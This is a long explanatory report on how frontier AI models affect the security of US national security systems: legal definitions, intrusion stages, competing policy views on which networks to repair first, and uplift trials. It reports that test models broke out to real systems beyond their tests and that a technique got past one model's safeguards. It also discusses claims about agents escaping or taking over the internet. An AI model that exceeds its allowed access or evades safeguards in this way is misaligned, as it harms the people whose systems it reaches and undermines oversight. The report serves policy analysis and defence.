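# Frontier AI models and the cybersecurity of national security systems

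## What national security systems are and how AI enters an attack on them

National security systems are the computer and communications systems that the United States government uses for intelligence, military command and weapons, along with any system that handles classified information. They range from the network that carries secret email between Washington and an embassy to the electronics inside a missile. Federal law puts them under different rules from the government's other computers. The White House's 2026 fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Defends America’s Warfighters and Intelligence Officers* calls them the country's "most sensitive computer systems". Foreign intelligence services have tried to break into them for decades.

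Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, have become good at reading code, finding flaws in it, writing programs that use those flaws, and operating a computer step by step, which together make up much of the work of a break-in. Network defenders need the same skills. How much the models change the danger to national security systems, and whether the government should repair these systems before others, depend partly on how the systems differ from ordinary networks and partly on which parts of an attacker's work a model can do.

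### The legal definition

The definition is in title 44 of the U.S. Code, at section 3552(b)(6). It starts from any information system, including any telecommunications system, that a federal agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or other organisation uses or operates on an agency's behalf. Such a system is a national security system if its function, operation or use

- involves intelligence activities;
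- involves cryptologic activities (making and breaking codes, roughly) related to national security;
- involves command and control of military forces;
- involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon or weapons system; or
- is critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions.

A system also qualifies, whatever its function, if it is protected at all times by the procedures for classified information. Congress made one exception, for "routine administrative and business applications", and listed payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management as examples.

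The exception limits only the last of the five functions, so a payroll system that stored classified information would still be a national security system. Barker (2003) wrote *Guideline for Identifying an Information System as a National Security System* for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets computer security standards for the rest of the government. The guideline turns the definition into six yes-or-no questions for agencies, one for each function and one for classified information, and a single yes makes a system a national security system. It also narrows the exception to systems that agencies use only for routine business, and it does not count a system as routine if deployed forces urgently depend on it.

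A targeting system is clearly a national security system because it serves command and control. It probably also counts as part of a weapons system, since Barker takes that term to include all the related equipment a weapon needs to work. A classified email network qualifies too. According to the State Department's *Networks* (2026), the department's ClassNet carries email and other information up to the Secret level and gives access to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's Secret-level network. An ordinary department's payroll system is not a national security system.

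Some embassy systems are legally national security systems and others are not. In 2016 the State Department Office of Inspector General used two lists that the department supplied, one of 60 national security systems and one of 216 systems that give access to personal information. The Chief of Mission and Special Embassy Programs Database was on the first list, although a civilian department runs it. The consular database and the personnel system were on the second. A foreign spy would presumably want to read those too, so the legal label is an imperfect guide to what an adversary wants.

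A system can also gain or lose the status. Under Barker's guideline, if the manager of a military or intelligence mission decides that a system is critical to the mission, the manager must tell the agency that owns the system. The designation lapses when the mission ends. If the owner disagrees with the designation, either side can take the dispute to the White House budget office and to the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), the interagency body that sets binding security rules for these systems.

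The 2026 presidential memorandum *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* uses a wider definition. It adds two groups of systems from a neighbouring section of the U.S. Code, *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary*: Pentagon systems and intelligence-agency systems holding information whose theft, alteration or loss "would have a debilitating impact" on the mission. The paragraphs covering these systems contain no exception for routine business, so a military logistics system could fall outside the older definition and inside the newer one.

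### How these systems differ from office networks

The State Department runs an unclassified network, OpenNet, and a classified one, ClassNet. OpenNet has word processing, email, internet browsing and many custom departmental programs. ClassNet is an internal network, and staff may install only hardware and software, including removable drives, that the department owns and a review board has approved. The separation seems to have held at least once, though the evidence is the department's own early statement. After intruders got into its unclassified email in 2014, officials stressed that the breach had not reached any classified system, according to eWeek's *State Department Shuts Down Unclassified Network to Upgrade Security*.

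An isolated, or air-gapped, network has no direct connection to the public internet. Many classified networks are isolated in this sense, but they can still connect to one another, as ClassNet does to SIPRNet, so an intruder inside one can reach the others more easily. The statute does not require a national security system to be isolated, and a system can qualify by its function alone, even if it holds no classified files.

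Information still has to cross between levels of classification, since an analyst on a secret network needs the day's open news and a soldier may need part of a secret report. The equipment for this is called a cross-domain solution. The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking and code-protecting agency, defines it in *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* as a controlled interface for moving or viewing information between security domains. Bachicha, who leads this work at Sandia National Laboratories, lists two common methods: a data diode, which lets data pass in one direction only, and "sneakernet", in which a person carries the data on a disk or drive. Both hinder attackers. For example, a malicious program that entered through a diode could not report back by the same route. They also slow defenders, because software updates have to make the same crossing.

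Old and custom software is common. According to OODA Loop's summary of a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, the State Department had completed security authorisation for only 44% of its nearly 500 information systems, and the report called for replacing outdated hardware and software. Those figures cover the whole department. Comparable public figures for classified systems are hard to find, but equipment inside a weapon tends to stay in service about as long as the weapon does. Custom code has mixed effects on security, because outsiders cannot easily buy a copy to practise on, but no outside researchers find and report its flaws.

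Changing a national security system takes time. Before a system goes into service, an official must formally accept its risks, a step called authorisation, or accreditation in older documents. CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022) covers the early part of the process, in which the agency rates the system and selects its security controls from a NIST catalogue. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a civilian agency, has its own checklist in *Authorizing Official Program Guidance Documents*. It starts with whether the system is a national security system, then covers risk assessment and categorisation, and it instructs applicants to use the rules available 180 days before they submit. A large change to an authorised system can reopen much of this process.

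National security systems still run largely on products that anyone can buy. ClassNet computers need current software patches and antivirus programs like any office machine. The White House memorandum provides for commercial cloud companies that host national security systems and for a commercial encryption standard. A flaw found in a widely sold operating system is also present on the isolated networks that use it. This is the main way that flaws AI finds elsewhere come to matter for classified systems.

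### Vulnerabilities, exploits and remediation

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. Developing an exploit can take an expert a long time, and many vulnerabilities never have one. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which the maker has no fix yet, usually because the maker does not know about it.

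A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. Once it is released, attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what the maker fixed, so the dangerous period for an organisation that is slow to install patches often begins on the day of release. Remediation is a broader term for removing a vulnerability or making it unusable, whether by patching, reconfiguring, isolating or replacing the system. The operator of a twenty-year-old radio controller whose manufacturer has gone out of business cannot patch it, but may be able to disconnect the port an attacker would use to reach it.

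### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists describe an attack as a sequence of stages. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, notes that AI threat models often borrow existing schemes, such as the Cyber Kill Chain and the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of techniques. The schemes differ in detail, but nearly all run from reconnaissance, through first access and movement inside the network, to theft or disruption.

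**Reconnaissance.** The attacker learns what equipment the target runs, who works there and which companies supply it. Most of this work is reading staff profiles, contract notices, technical manuals and network scan results. A model can read far more of this material than a person can, in any language, and list likely ways in. An isolated network offers little to scan from outside, so the attacker focuses on contractors and staff instead. Defenders can use a model to survey their own organisation in the same way, which may reveal forgotten machines and stale accounts.

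Intruders commonly first get into a system through phishing (messages that trick someone into opening a file or giving up a password), through stolen passwords, or by exploiting a vulnerability in an internet-facing machine. A model saves labour on all of these. It writes fluent messages suited to the recipient, and it searches code for vulnerabilities, which used to take scarce experts. ASIS International quotes the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large panel of researchers, as finding "particularly strong evidence" that AI helps discover vulnerabilities. A model cannot get malicious code onto an isolated network by itself, because someone or something has to carry it in, such as an insider, an infected drive or a supplier's compromised update. The defender's best use of a model at this stage is to search the same code for vulnerabilities before the attacker does. The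 software's owner usually has an advantage because it has the source code and design documents, while the attacker often has only the finished program.

**Movement through the network.** The first machine an intruder reaches is seldom the one they want, so they have to explore, collect passwords, gain higher privileges and move from computer to computer, which specialists call lateral movement. This is slow work with many dead ends, and the intruder must remember what has already failed. An AI model that can keep track of a long task saves many hours of skilled work, but it needs somewhere to run. Malware (malicious software) can query an AI model while it runs, and Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports the first known case of this. On an isolated network, the malware normally couldn't reach a model unless the attacker had brought one in or found one already inside.

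Defenders have a chance to detect an intruder who moves through a network, because each step leaves traces in logs, though usually far more than analysts have time to read. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* that the NSA's cybersecurity chief expects tasks that now take days or weeks to go "much faster" with AI. If that works in practice, intruders will have less time to explore unobserved.

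**Theft or disruption.** In the last stage of an attack, the attacker copies information out (exfiltration), alters it, or stops the system working. These correspond to the three parts of information security in the U.S. Code: confidentiality, integrity and availability. An attacker who steals documents has to find the few that matter, and an early assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected AI summaries to help attackers pick out the most valuable data. To corrupt a targeting system without anyone noticing, an attacker has to know how that particular system behaves, and there may be very little public text about it for a model to have learned from. Defenders can use models to spot unusual transfers, work out what an intruder touched and rebuild damaged systems faster.

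Attackers are already using AI along most of this sequence. In 2025 the NCSC judged it almost certain that attackers were using AI for reconnaissance, vulnerability research, social engineering, basic malware and processing stolen data. It expected that, up to 2027, AI would mostly make familiar kinds of attack more frequent and more effective. The Frontier Model Forum goes further, saying that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used advanced agents, meaning models that act through software tools, for reconnaissance, exploitation, lateral movement and exfiltration.

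### Unskilled attackers, skilled teams and attacks without people

Claims that AI "helps hackers" run together three different effects.

A model can help unskilled people do things they could not do before. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much a model improves a person's or group's results compared with the tools they would otherwise use. Uplift for novices mainly increases the number of attackers, which most threatens schools, hospitals and small companies. It probably matters less for a classified network, where an attacker also needs a way across the air gap and some knowledge of what is on the other side, though small defence contractors are much more exposed.

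A model can also speed up people who are already skilled. The number of teams stays about the same, but each one looks at more targets, writes exploits sooner and wastes less time on dead ends. This effect is the most relevant to national security systems, because the states that already try to break into them have skilled teams. The law firm Mishcon de Reya summarises the expectation that the most advanced AI-enabled operations will stay with highly capable states, which can adapt models or build their own, while most other groups rely more on commercial tools. An experiment that gives a chatbot to beginners is very weak evidence of what a skilled team would gain.

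In an autonomous attack, the model chooses and carries out the steps, whether or not a person set the goal. The attacker no longer needs an operator for every intrusion, so the number of attacks depends more on computing power and money than on trained staff. The model's own skill only partly explains how such attacks are possible. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied misuse of its products and concluded in 2026 that scaffolding would come to distinguish the most dangerous users. Scaffolding is the surrounding code and tools that let a model link attack stages together without a person in between.

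The evidence on autonomy has also dated fastest. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report still found that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* attributed this to agents running irrelevant commands, losing track of what they had done and being unable to recover from simple errors. AI's largest role at that time was in preparing attacks, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Models released later in the year have gone well past those limits.

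The three effects also call for different defences. A developer that blocks suspicious requests can stop many novices, but it can't stop a state that runs its own model or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. Against faster skilled teams, fixing vulnerabilities quickly matters most. Against autonomous attacks, defenders also have to detect and respond roughly as fast as the software acts. That may be the hardest of the three defences to arrange on a network where every change goes through a review board.

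## Four views on which networks to protect first

Officials and security experts mostly agree that frontier models have become good at finding vulnerabilities. They disagree about which networks this endangers most, and so about where limited engineers, testing time and money should go first. Four views cover most of what they argued in 2026. Hardly anyone set out a full argument in public, so the numbered premises below are reconstructed from what each side wrote or told reporters. Some of the people named would accept a view's premises but not its conclusion.

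Much of the dispute started in spring 2026, when Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting flaws, and limited access to the roughly 200 members of a programme called Project Glasswing. In June the company released Fable 5 to the public, with similar abilities and added safeguards against misuse. The dates of the statements below matter because claims made in June about the limits of the best models were often out of date by December.

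### Repair the most sensitive government systems first

1. Frontier models have greatly reduced the time, skill and money it takes to find a vulnerability and build an exploit.
2. Hostile states will have models this capable within months, if they don't have them already.
3. The most sensitive government systems contain vulnerabilities that such models can find.
4. A break-in to these systems would do more damage than a break-in almost anywhere else.

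Conclusion: the government should repair these systems urgently, ahead of others.

The first premise received its broadest official support on 22 June 2026, from the heads of six cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The signatories included David Imbordino, the NSA's cybersecurity director, and Nick Andersen, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), they wrote that AI lowers barriers for attackers and shortens the time between discovering a vulnerability and exploiting it. They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

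The agency heads asked leaders to cut unnecessary access and outside connections, patch faster, deal with systems that their makers no longer support, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse for breaches. They acknowledged that none of this was new, but argued that organisations could no longer put it off.

This is good support for acting urgently but weaker support for protecting classified systems first. The agency heads addressed leaders across industry, wrote mostly about boards, investors and business continuity, and did not single out classified or military systems. They came closest when they warned that slow patching is especially risky for operational systems with long update cycles, and when they called unsupported systems "strategic liabilities". Both remarks apply to much of the equipment inside weapons.

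British officials have since used stronger language, but their warnings again cover everyone. On 1 December Peter Haigh wrote, in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two models had just solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which had no planted flaw, and that the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. Four days later, Britain's spy chief told the world to prepare for "broad, complex cyber disruption ahead", according to Associated Press' *British Spy Chief Warns of AI’s ‘Catastrophic Risks’ and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026).

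Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argues that the United States has about six months to build defences. That deadline depends on when rivals catch up, which the Five Eyes statement did not address directly. Its estimate of "months" was for when frontier models would transform cyber operations, whoever owns them. In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, Carol Kuntz and Lauryn Williams wrote that most assessments have China either already in possession of such capabilities or slightly less than a year away. Himes's figure is near the middle of that range.

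Six months would also limit which repairs an agency could make. It could install overdue patches, remove stale accounts and disconnect equipment that doesn't need a connection. It probably could not replace the electronics in a weapon or rewrite a large custom program, since a big change to an authorised system can reopen much of the approval process. So even someone who fully accepts Himes's deadline should expect most of the early work to be routine.

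The third premise rests mainly on a test of Mythos against classified systems. Senator Mark Warner said in June that the model broke into almost all of them within hours. The official quoted in Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* confirmed that the model found vulnerabilities within hours, but not that it exploited them that quickly. Either account is enough to support the premise, which is only that the flaws exist and that a model can find them.

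The remaining claim, about damage, is the main reason to protect classified systems first, because the rest of the argument would apply nearly as well to a hospital. People who hold this view tend to take the claim for granted, but there are reasons for it. Once a foreign intelligence service learns the name of a source, a government can't undo the loss the way a company can restore a database from a backup. If a command system fails during a war, there may be no time to fix it. However, an attack on a water utility or a hospital can kill people directly, and it could happen in peacetime.

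### Hardened networks are difficult to reach

1. An attacker has to get onto a hardened network before exploiting anything on it, and there are few ways on.
2. A model needs an expert to direct it before it finds serious problems.
3. Many flaws that a model finds are out of an attacker's reach, or useless in the real system.
4. Established controls, such as isolation, detection and segmentation (dividing a network into parts with guarded passages between them), also work against AI-driven attacks.

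Operators of hardened networks should strengthen their existing controls and upgrade on a planned schedule rather than treat each AI finding as an emergency.

The plainest version came a week after the Five Eyes statement, in *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), where three faculty members of IANS, a security advisory firm, responded to the news about Mythos and classified systems. Jake Williams said that "the attack surface in classified networks is ridiculously low", meaning that outsiders have very few points where they could try to get in. Adrian Sanabria said that months of evidence showed that Mythos needed an expert's direction to find significant problems, and that he had seen nothing to the contrary. Aaron Turner advised operators of classified networks to consider further segmentation, with "extreme isolation" for systems that are hard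 to update.

IANS recommended that experts check whether each flaw is reachable and exploitable before anyone raises the alarm. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner's claim in The Economist, said taking the claim literally would be a mistake.

Williams's point about access seems right for most criminals, who have no way onto an isolated network and little reason to look for one. It is less reassuring about foreign intelligence services, which can recruit an insider or tamper with a supplier's update. Once such a service has a foothold, the small number of ways in no longer helps, and the danger depends on how many old flaws remain on the machines inside. His point also covers only some of the systems at issue, since not every national security system is isolated.

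Later evidence has weakened Sanabria's claim the most. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that over the summer, while developers were testing their models' hacking skills, some models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got through to real systems outside the tests. By December two models had solved the British institute's hardest test. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a model can't find anything serious without an expert's guidance. The summer incidents do support the claim about established controls, however, since in most of them the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. The title of a November NCSC post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, describes attacks by AI agents in much the same way.

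A second group of sceptics argued in September against the idea that rogue AI will seize the internet. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne told Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, that people were using cybersecurity as "an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued that Anthropic's most capable models could not copy themselves out and run on outside machines, because they need what are in effect supercomputers. His argument does not apply to a state that deliberately runs a model in its own data centres.

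In the same article, Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, mostly recommended controls on the AI agents themselves: monitoring what they do, limiting their permissions and detecting odd behaviour. An AI company can apply these controls to its own agents, but a defence ministry can't apply them to an adversary's.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the NCSC, called this "not a credible warning" because it didn't explain how the exploitation would work, how the hijacked machines would stay hijacked, or how the operation would escape law enforcement. It is fair to hold warnings about classified networks to the same standard. A persuasive one would describe in general terms how the attacker gets onto the network, what the model adds after that, and why the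 defenders wouldn't notice.

This view is closer to the call for urgent repair than it first appears. Turner wanted to isolate old systems because AI may deliver exploits faster than operators can update those systems, which largely concedes the point about attack costs. Isolating a system is also a form of remediation. The two views still differ on whether to fix flaws or make them harder to reach, and on how much ordinary work to interrupt.

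### Weaker civilian networks and shared software first

1. AI will bring more attacks, and attackers mostly choose targets that are easy to break into.
2. Small companies, local utilities and open-source software projects are among the easiest targets, and they lack the money and staff to fix this alone.
3. Classified systems run many of the same commercial and open-source products, so a repair made by the supplier protects them too.

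Conclusion: the government should put its first effort into weak civilian networks and widely shared software.

Kuntz and Williams make the most detailed case for the second premise. In the CSIS strategy, they describe small businesses and locally run water and electricity utilities as traditional soft targets, including for sophisticated states. They say these organisations and open-source projects lack money, urgency and technical expertise, and so expect them to adopt better practices slowly unless the government steps in. Utilities also have old industrial control systems, some of which need custom repairs. Small firms may be getting safer as they move their data to large cloud providers, though their connections to the cloud remain a weak point and some firms will not move.

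They want Congress to fund repairs in the weakest sectors, and a coalition of technology companies to release some of its defensive tools as open source and lend its experts. General-purpose patches would also be open source. They see purchasing as the most direct lever the executive branch already has. Companies would help agencies write baseline security requirements, and six months after these were ready, the White House budget office would apply them to all software the federal government buys. The same companies would be available to advise national security agencies, which need more confidentiality.

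The shared-software premise matters here because a supplier that makes its product more secure to satisfy the Agriculture Department usually sells the same product to the Pentagon.

However, the CSIS strategy doesn't go as far as ranking classified systems second. Kuntz and Williams want every business and agency that uses enterprise software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months, and they want Congress to require or encourage a comprehensive diagnosis of both government and civilian networks. They also repeat the claim that Mythos could breach the most sensitive classified systems within hours. Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, paid for the work, and Google would presumably benefit from a programme of AI-enabled defence across the economy, but people with no such tie describe the weak sectors in the same way.

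Kemba Walden, a former acting US national cyber director, argued in Fortune (2026) in April that with the arrival of Mythos, the "technical debt" of American infrastructure, the accumulated cost of keeping old systems running instead of replacing them, is coming due. She said large corporations are better prepared than the under-resourced state and local agencies that run some water and power systems. Witnesses at a June hearing of the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) likewise stressed basic security at state and local level. In November, the head of the NCSC predicted AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, and the agency blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed (NCSC's *Cyber chief*).

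The evidence that attackers prefer easy targets is thinner than one might expect. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, in which at least one in five cyber incidents hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees, and about a quarter of those involved an attacker exploiting a vulnerability. Multiplying the two gives roughly one incident in twenty as a floor for vulnerability attacks on smaller companies. That is a real problem, but the vast majority of companies have fewer than 1,000 employees, so a share of one in five would not by itself show that attackers favour them. (The words "at least" leave room for a much higher share.)

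The premise that attackers will choose easy targets also depends on their motive. A criminal who wants money can take it from any poorly defended company, but a foreign intelligence service that wants submarine patrol routes has to break into a network that holds them. The NCSC judges in its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. If so, the spies who already target classified systems will keep targeting them, with better tools. The premise works better for states that want to cause disruption, because a power cut is useful to them even if the utility was easy to break into. It also works for spies when the easy target is a small contractor that holds defence secrets.

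The third premise is stronger, and people who would protect classified systems first have good reason to accept it. Repairing a popular operating system once helps every network that uses it. But classified networks get the benefit late, because each patch has to cross the air gap and pass review, and by then its release has shown attackers where the flaw is. Many repairs to shared software could therefore leave a classified network that patches slowly more exposed for a while, unless its operators start patching faster. Repairs to shared products also don't fix custom code that exists only inside the government.

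### Wide access for defenders

1. A model that can find flaws for an attacker can find the same flaws for a defender.
2. Adversaries have, or will soon have, models nearly as good as the best American ones, so keeping those from defenders does little to prevent attacks.
3. Defenders who have the models can find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them.
4. Lack of access to good models is an important part of what holds defenders back.

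Conclusion: the government should let as many defenders as possible use the best models, and restrict them as little as it safely can.

On 14 June 2026, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an open letter called "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". It asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift an export restriction that had led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. SC Media counted 126 signatures soon afterwards, including those of at least 26 current and former chief security officers and 21 chief executives. Signatories included Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, and the chief executive of the security company Sophos.

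The signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The government had acted over a technique for getting around Fable's safeguards. The signatories replied that the technique unlocked only secure code review, which they regarded as defensive work, and that people could do the same with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, other Anthropic models, or Kimi 2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They put Chinese open-weight models only months behind the best American ones and thought the Chinese government likely had private capabilities beyond those. On this reasoning, restricting a model mostly takes tools away from people who obey the restriction.

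SC Media quoted two critics of the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who also opposed the export directive, accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security company, said the letter's statements "contradict each other". He also pointed out that most defenders still could not use Mythos if the government lifted the restriction, because Project Glasswing is exclusive.

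There is a tension in the letter. If other models can do nearly the same work, the suspension of Mythos and Fable can't have hurt defenders much, but if it was very damaging, the two models must be considerably better than the alternatives, and the government had more reason to worry about who uses them. The signatories could answer that even a modest advantage matters when defenders are short of time, and that the restriction doesn't hinder an adversary with its own models. That seems reasonable, but it makes the harm moderate. Many signatories also run or work for security companies, which may well use these models in their products, so they have both relevant experience and a commercial interest.

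The Five Eyes agency heads accept part of this view. They wrote that AI offers powerful defensive tools, and that defenders must use it to move faster because adversaries already do. Kuntz and Williams accept more of it. The central idea of the CSIS strategy is that defenders should use frontier models to find and patch existing flaws, then use AI to monitor for new flaws and attacks, so that they can make repairs before an adversary can act. Kuntz and Williams also support trusted-access programmes and a 30-day government review of new models before release.

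They also recommend that the government not keep secret any vulnerabilities it discovers during such reviews. Intelligence agencies have sometimes kept zero-days for spying. Kuntz and Williams argue that this makes little sense for a flaw that a rival could reasonably find within a few months, and that the United States should use its short lead to make repairs. Their recommendation matters for national security systems because a flaw kept secret for use against a foreign network may remain unrepaired in the same product on a classified American network. Intelligence agencies would lose some access to foreign systems under this policy, and they would probably dispute how soon rivals would find each flaw.

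The most serious objection to wide access concerns the third premise. Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's NCSC, wants AI defence to succeed, but he argued in September, in NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. Martin explains Chismon's reasoning. An attack clearly succeeds or fails, so software can keep trying until an exploit works. Defenders often can't tell whether they have succeeded, because a quiet network may be secure or may contain an intruder nobody has noticed. A failed attack also usually does the attacker little harm, while defenders work on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the service they meant to protect. Someone therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

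Chismon's argument is especially strong for national security systems. A patch that takes down a company's email for an afternoon is embarrassing, but one that takes down an air defence network could be disastrous, which is why review boards exist. Rather than waiting, he recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts, and judging further automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By those criteria, a model that reads source code and lists suspected flaws is fairly safe because it changes nothing, while one that installs its own patches on a command system is very risky. Kuntz and Williams similarly concede that the best results from AI defence still come from controlled or pilot settings.

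So the first premise can be true while the third is false. A model may find the same hundred flaws for both sides, but the attacker needs only one or two, while the defender has to repair or block nearly all the dangerous ones without breaking anything. However, Martin reported in late September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. This is mildly encouraging for people who favour wide access, but it is weak evidence about spying, because competent spies try to avoid detection.

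### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Six factual questions separate the four views, and each bears on particular premises.

| Question | Premises it tests |
|---|---|
| How much do the models help human attackers? | Sensitive systems first, premise 1: models cut the time, skill and money an attack takes. Weaker networks first, premise 1: AI brings more attacks on easy targets. |
| What can the models do on their own? | Sensitive systems first, premise 1, as far as it concerns the cost of skilled labour. Hardened networks, premise 2: a model needs an expert to direct it. |
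| How long until adversaries catch up? | Sensitive systems first, premise 2: hostile states will have such models within months. Wide access, premise 2: withholding models does little to prevent attacks. |
| Do test results carry over to real networks? | Sensitive systems first, premise 3: the models can find flaws in these systems. Hardened networks, premises 1, 3 and 4: access is difficult, many flaws are unusable, and known controls work. Weaker networks first, premise 3: classified systems share the same flawed products. |
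| Can defenders repair flaws before attackers exploit them? | Weaker networks first, premise 3: repairs by suppliers protect classified systems. Wide access, premise 3: defenders with the models can outpace attackers. |
| Can defenders get and use the models? | Weaker networks first, premise 2: small organisations can't fix their problems alone. Wide access, premises 1 and 4: defenders can find the same flaws, and lack of access holds them back. |

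The answers will not all support one view. If AI gives human attackers more help, gains for beginners strengthen the case for protecting weak civilian networks first, while gains for skilled teams strengthen the case for starting with classified ones. A single average figure for uplift would hide this difference.

Two views are stronger if adversaries will catch up soon, because repairing sensitive systems is then more urgent and restricting American models is less useful. If adversaries need several years, agencies could repair their systems in an orderly way, and there would be a better case for limiting the strongest models to a few trusted users in the meantime.

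Repair speed also affects what to do first. If the danger to classified networks is as great as Warner's account suggests, but operators can't patch them in under a year, the best immediate response is Turner's recommendation to isolate the old systems more strictly and watch them more closely. Someone who fully accepts the case for urgent repair could therefore still spend the first six months on the sceptics' programme.

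None of the six questions tests the premise that a break-in to a sensitive government system does more damage than one elsewhere. Evidence can show how likely each kind of attack is and what it would disrupt. But whether the theft of war plans is worse than a week without clean water in a large city is partly a value judgement, so two people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about which networks to protect first.

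## How much do the models help human attackers?

A model's score on a hacking test is a poor guide to how much the model would help a person, because that also depends on the person's skill. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. An expert would save a little time by using it for those tasks. A beginner who couldn't do them alone might gain a great deal, or nothing if they don't know what to ask for or can't tell whether the answer worked.

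Expert testing before release often has the same gap. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that reports by red teams, the specialists who try to get harmful help out of a model, rarely include a baseline for what a motivated person could do with ordinary tools such as web search.

### How an uplift trial works

The standard way to measure how much a model helps attackers, known as uplift, is a randomised controlled trial, as in medicine. Researchers recruit participants, record their skill levels, and randomly give some of them an AI model, while the rest form a control group without one. Both groups attempt the same tasks. Random assignment should make the groups similar on average in talent and motivation, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model. If 40% of beginners with the model complete an attack and 25% of those without it do, the uplift is 15 percentage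 points.

In the better trials, participants attempt a whole attack chain, from first access to the final goal, because every step has to work. Someone with an 80% chance at each of five steps completes all five only about 33% of the time. If a model raises each chance to 90%, they succeed about 59% of the time. But if they still can't complete one of the steps, help with the other four doesn't change the outcome. A total score on separate questions can hide both effects.

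*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several ways such trials can go wrong. Members of the control group may secretly use a chatbot, which makes the uplift look smaller than it is. The developer may update the model partway through. Small trials can miss real effects, and a result for one model and one kind of user may not hold for others. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials. The interviewees described similar problems with fast-changing models and users whose habits keep changing.

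### RAND's trial with 2025 chatbots

UK AISI commissioned RAND, an American research institute, to run a trial on hacking by lower-skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants, ranging from novices to people with technical backgrounds. Half had access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and they included three complete attack chains.

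Access to AI mostly had no statistically significant effect on whether participants completed a whole chain. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI.

Novices benefited most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the model gave people some basic skills, or enough encouragement to keep going, rather than improving their work evenly across the chain. Experienced attackers have presumably learned those basics already.

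Among people who finished a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not significant either. They are also hard to interpret, because random assignment makes the full groups comparable but not the people who finished. If AI helped some weaker novices finish instead of giving up, the finishers with AI would include more slow workers, and the 2.2 figure would understate how much AI sped novices up.

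Refusals reduced the benefit. Half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up attempts. The trial therefore measured the help people get from commercial products with safeguards.

### What "not significant" means here

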